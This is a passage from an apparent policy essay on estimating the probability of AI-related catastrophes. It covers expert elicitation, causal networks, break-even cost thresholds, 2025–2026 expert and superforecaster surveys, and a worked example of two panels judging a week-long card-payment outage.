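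An expert's 25% chance of catastrophe might reflect 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% certainty that it won't. It might also reflect 0.1% certainty that it will and 0.3% certainty that it won't, with the other 99.6% unknown. The catastrophe would then have a Plausibility of 99.7%, which means only that there is almost no evidence against it. Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against the event, as well as how likely it is. The extra answers are useful, though Lohn concedes that they are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

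Ranking scenarios by likelihood is easier than estimating their probabilities. A panel might agree that a week without card payments is more likely than a flood across the capital without agreeing on the probability of either. A ranking helps a government decide what to prepare for first, but to decide how much to spend, it also needs the list to include an event with a known frequency, like the supervisor's earthquake.

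A panel judging the risk of an attack should estimate the number of attempts separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of groups that might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it would do. If ten groups each made two attempts a year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% a year. Defenders can learn about the success rate by testing their own systems, but the number of attempts is up to the attackers and much harder to estimate. Climate storylines separate a flood from the weather pattern behind it for the same reason.

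In *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing*, finance professor Riccardo Rebonato extends this idea to longer chains of causes. To answer Berkowitz's complaint that nobody knows whether to worry about a stress test's results, he proposes a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Experts estimate the chance of each effect given its immediate causes.

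In a simple example, John may slip on the pavement outside his house. Rain or a garden sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes him more likely to slip. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, the cause doesn't affect his chance of slipping. The experts therefore need only eight probabilities: one each for rain and the sprinkler, four for a wet pavement given each combination of the two, and two for slipping on a wet or a dry pavement. Without the network, they would need 15 to cover every combination of the four events. If the first six probabilities imply a 40% chance of a wet pavement, and John has a 2% chance of slipping when it is wet and 0.1% when it is dry, his overall chance of slipping is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or 0.86%.

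Rebonato argues that people find such conditional questions fairly easy. You would struggle to estimate the chance that a car will hit you tomorrow, or that you will end up in hospital, but you could safely guess that *if* a car hits you, your chance of going to hospital is 40% to 60%.

That is true, but the network still needs the chance that the car hits you, which accident statistics can supply. For a new kind of attack, the first probability in the chain may be unknown. A network can also leave out a cause that nobody thought of.

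Rebonato varies the experts' answers in a realistic network, letting a 50% become anything from about 30% to 65%, and finds that only a handful of them change the result much. A panel can concentrate on those. In *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, Rebonato asks for a result of at least the right order of magnitude, rather than an exact one, when a test determines how much capital a bank needs. One of his examples is the break-up of the euro, which was quite plausible in the summer of 2012 but had no precedent in the data.

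### How precise the odds have to be

Often an official needs to know only whether a probability is above or below a certain level, as with the team for tracing cyberattacks. A measure that costs £10 million a year and would avert a £2 billion loss pays for itself on average if

p > £10 million / £2 billion = 0.5% a year

This break-even test is a simpler version of the rule that Hart and Lowe used to choose a bank's capital. A panel that puts the probability between 1% and 4% can recommend the measure, and a panel that puts it between 0.1% and 0.4% can reject it, without narrowing the range. More research is worth paying for mainly when the range includes the break-even probability of 0.5%.

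The test must account for attackers who switch targets. If the measure would lead half of them to do the same damage elsewhere, it would avert only £1 billion on average, and the break-even probability would rise to 1%. Averages can also be a poor guide to a loss so large that the country might never recover, and people may reasonably pay more to prevent such a loss than the test would justify.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates of the risk from AI and would help even if that risk were negligible. Such policies have a break-even probability close to zero. They are a good place to start, but other measures are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. Rejecting those measures requires a judgment about the probability, just as adopting them does.

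### What experts said in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have recently asked experts for probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

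For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, then assuming they took practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
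|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The two columns make the estimates conditional on defences, though the experts may have had different precautions in mind. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They give a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% for uncertainty in the panel's average, but individual experts differed far more, most of all about catastrophic outcomes.

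The figures also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered for the survey.

The opening of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out most of these qualifications, much as Narayanan and Kapoor feared. It put the odds at "one-in-five" that within five years AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people. In the survey, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would have counted, and the figure assumed no new precautions.

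The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced. In May and June 2026 it asked about AI disasters of different sizes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the answers depended on how fast AI improved:

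| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers are the start of an exceedance curve for AI, since they give a probability for more than one level of severity. The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

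The best test so far of whether such beliefs respond to evidence is a survey about biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of their expertise. In another scenario with a dangerous AI capability, the median was 1.25%, or 0.4% with two sets of safeguards in place.

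Most participants expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By the experts' own figures, the risk was then closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a very similar question, and the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two panels had different members, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent, but conditional forecasts may be a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition is met.

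The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. After learning this, 65 of the forecasters estimated the epidemic risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

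So the forecasters changed their beliefs in response to evidence, but not by much. Their original estimates had varied widely, with a quarter of them at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Parry and colleagues found that the estimates were much closer together in the second survey, when the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. Those who predicted the trial best had put the epidemic risk at 0.18%, not very different from the rest, so using only their estimates would have changed the answer little.

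It also isn't clear which kind of expert to prefer. Superforecasters did better than biologists at predicting the trial. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says it is still an open question whether accuracy on such questions is related to accuracy about distant catastrophes.

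Good expert panels are slow and expensive, and few people know both AI and the danger in question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore uses a panel of language models alongside a human panel, and combines estimates in a causal network. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some workshop participants worried about the lack of evidence that language models work as substitutes for human experts, though there was also strong interest in testing them.

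### Two panels and a week without card payments

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how the country would cope if attackers used AI to shut down card payments. It asks two panels, one led by Osei and one by Lind, whether to test an outage of a day, a week or a month. Both choose a week and call a month too remote. The ministry then asks the panels for bounds on the annual probabilities of these outages.

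| Outage lasting at least | Osei's panel | Lind's panel |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 5% to 20% | 0.5% to 2% |
| A week | 1% to 4% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| A month | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.005% to 0.03% |
| *Lowest probability worth testing* | *1%* | *0.1%* |

Osei's panel considers a month-long outage about as likely as Lind's considers a week-long one, although the panels had seemed to agree. The difference matters if the ministry can buy a back-up system for £10 million a year that would avert £2 billion of losses in an outage of a week or more. The system is worth buying if the annual probability of such an outage is above 0.5%, so on their own estimates Osei's panel should recommend it and Lind's should not.

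The ministry can find the source of the disagreement by asking each panel how likely a serious attempt is to succeed and how often it expects one. Both panels think a serious attempt has a 2% to 4% chance of stopping payments for at least a week, given present defences. But Osei's panel expects one every one or two years, while Lind's expects one every 10 to 20 years. Another test of the defences wouldn't settle the disagreement, though better intelligence about attackers might.

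The bounds also show that Osei's panel was wrong to dismiss a month-long outage as too remote. Suppose that a different measure, also costing £10 million a year, would avert a £20 billion loss in an outage of a month or more. It breaks even at a probability of 0.05%, and the panel puts the probability at 0.1% or higher. The panel made this mistake because it applied the same 1% threshold to every outage, without considering how much more damage a longer one would do.

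After correcting this, the panel could disclose its judgment in one paragraph:

> We tested a scenario in which an attack using AI stops card payments nationwide for a week. We put the chance of such an outage lasting at least a week at 1% to 4% during 2027, assuming that present defences stay in place. We did not test a month-long outage because we put its chance at 0.1% to 0.5%, below our 1% cut-off for testing. Even at 0.1%, spending £20 million a year to prevent it would be justified. These figures are our beliefs, since we know of no comparable attack. Two of our nine members put the chance of a week-long outage below 1%. We are least sure how often someone will make a serious attempt, and we assumed once every one or two years. We will revise these figures in June, or sooner if defences change or we learn of an attempt.

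The panel might leave the cut-off and the assumption about attempts out of a public version, in case they helped an attacker. Lind's panel could write much the same paragraph, but with lower probabilities and the assumption that attempts are rarer. A minister who read both panels' paragraphs would know to ask the intelligence services about attempts before deciding on the back-up system.
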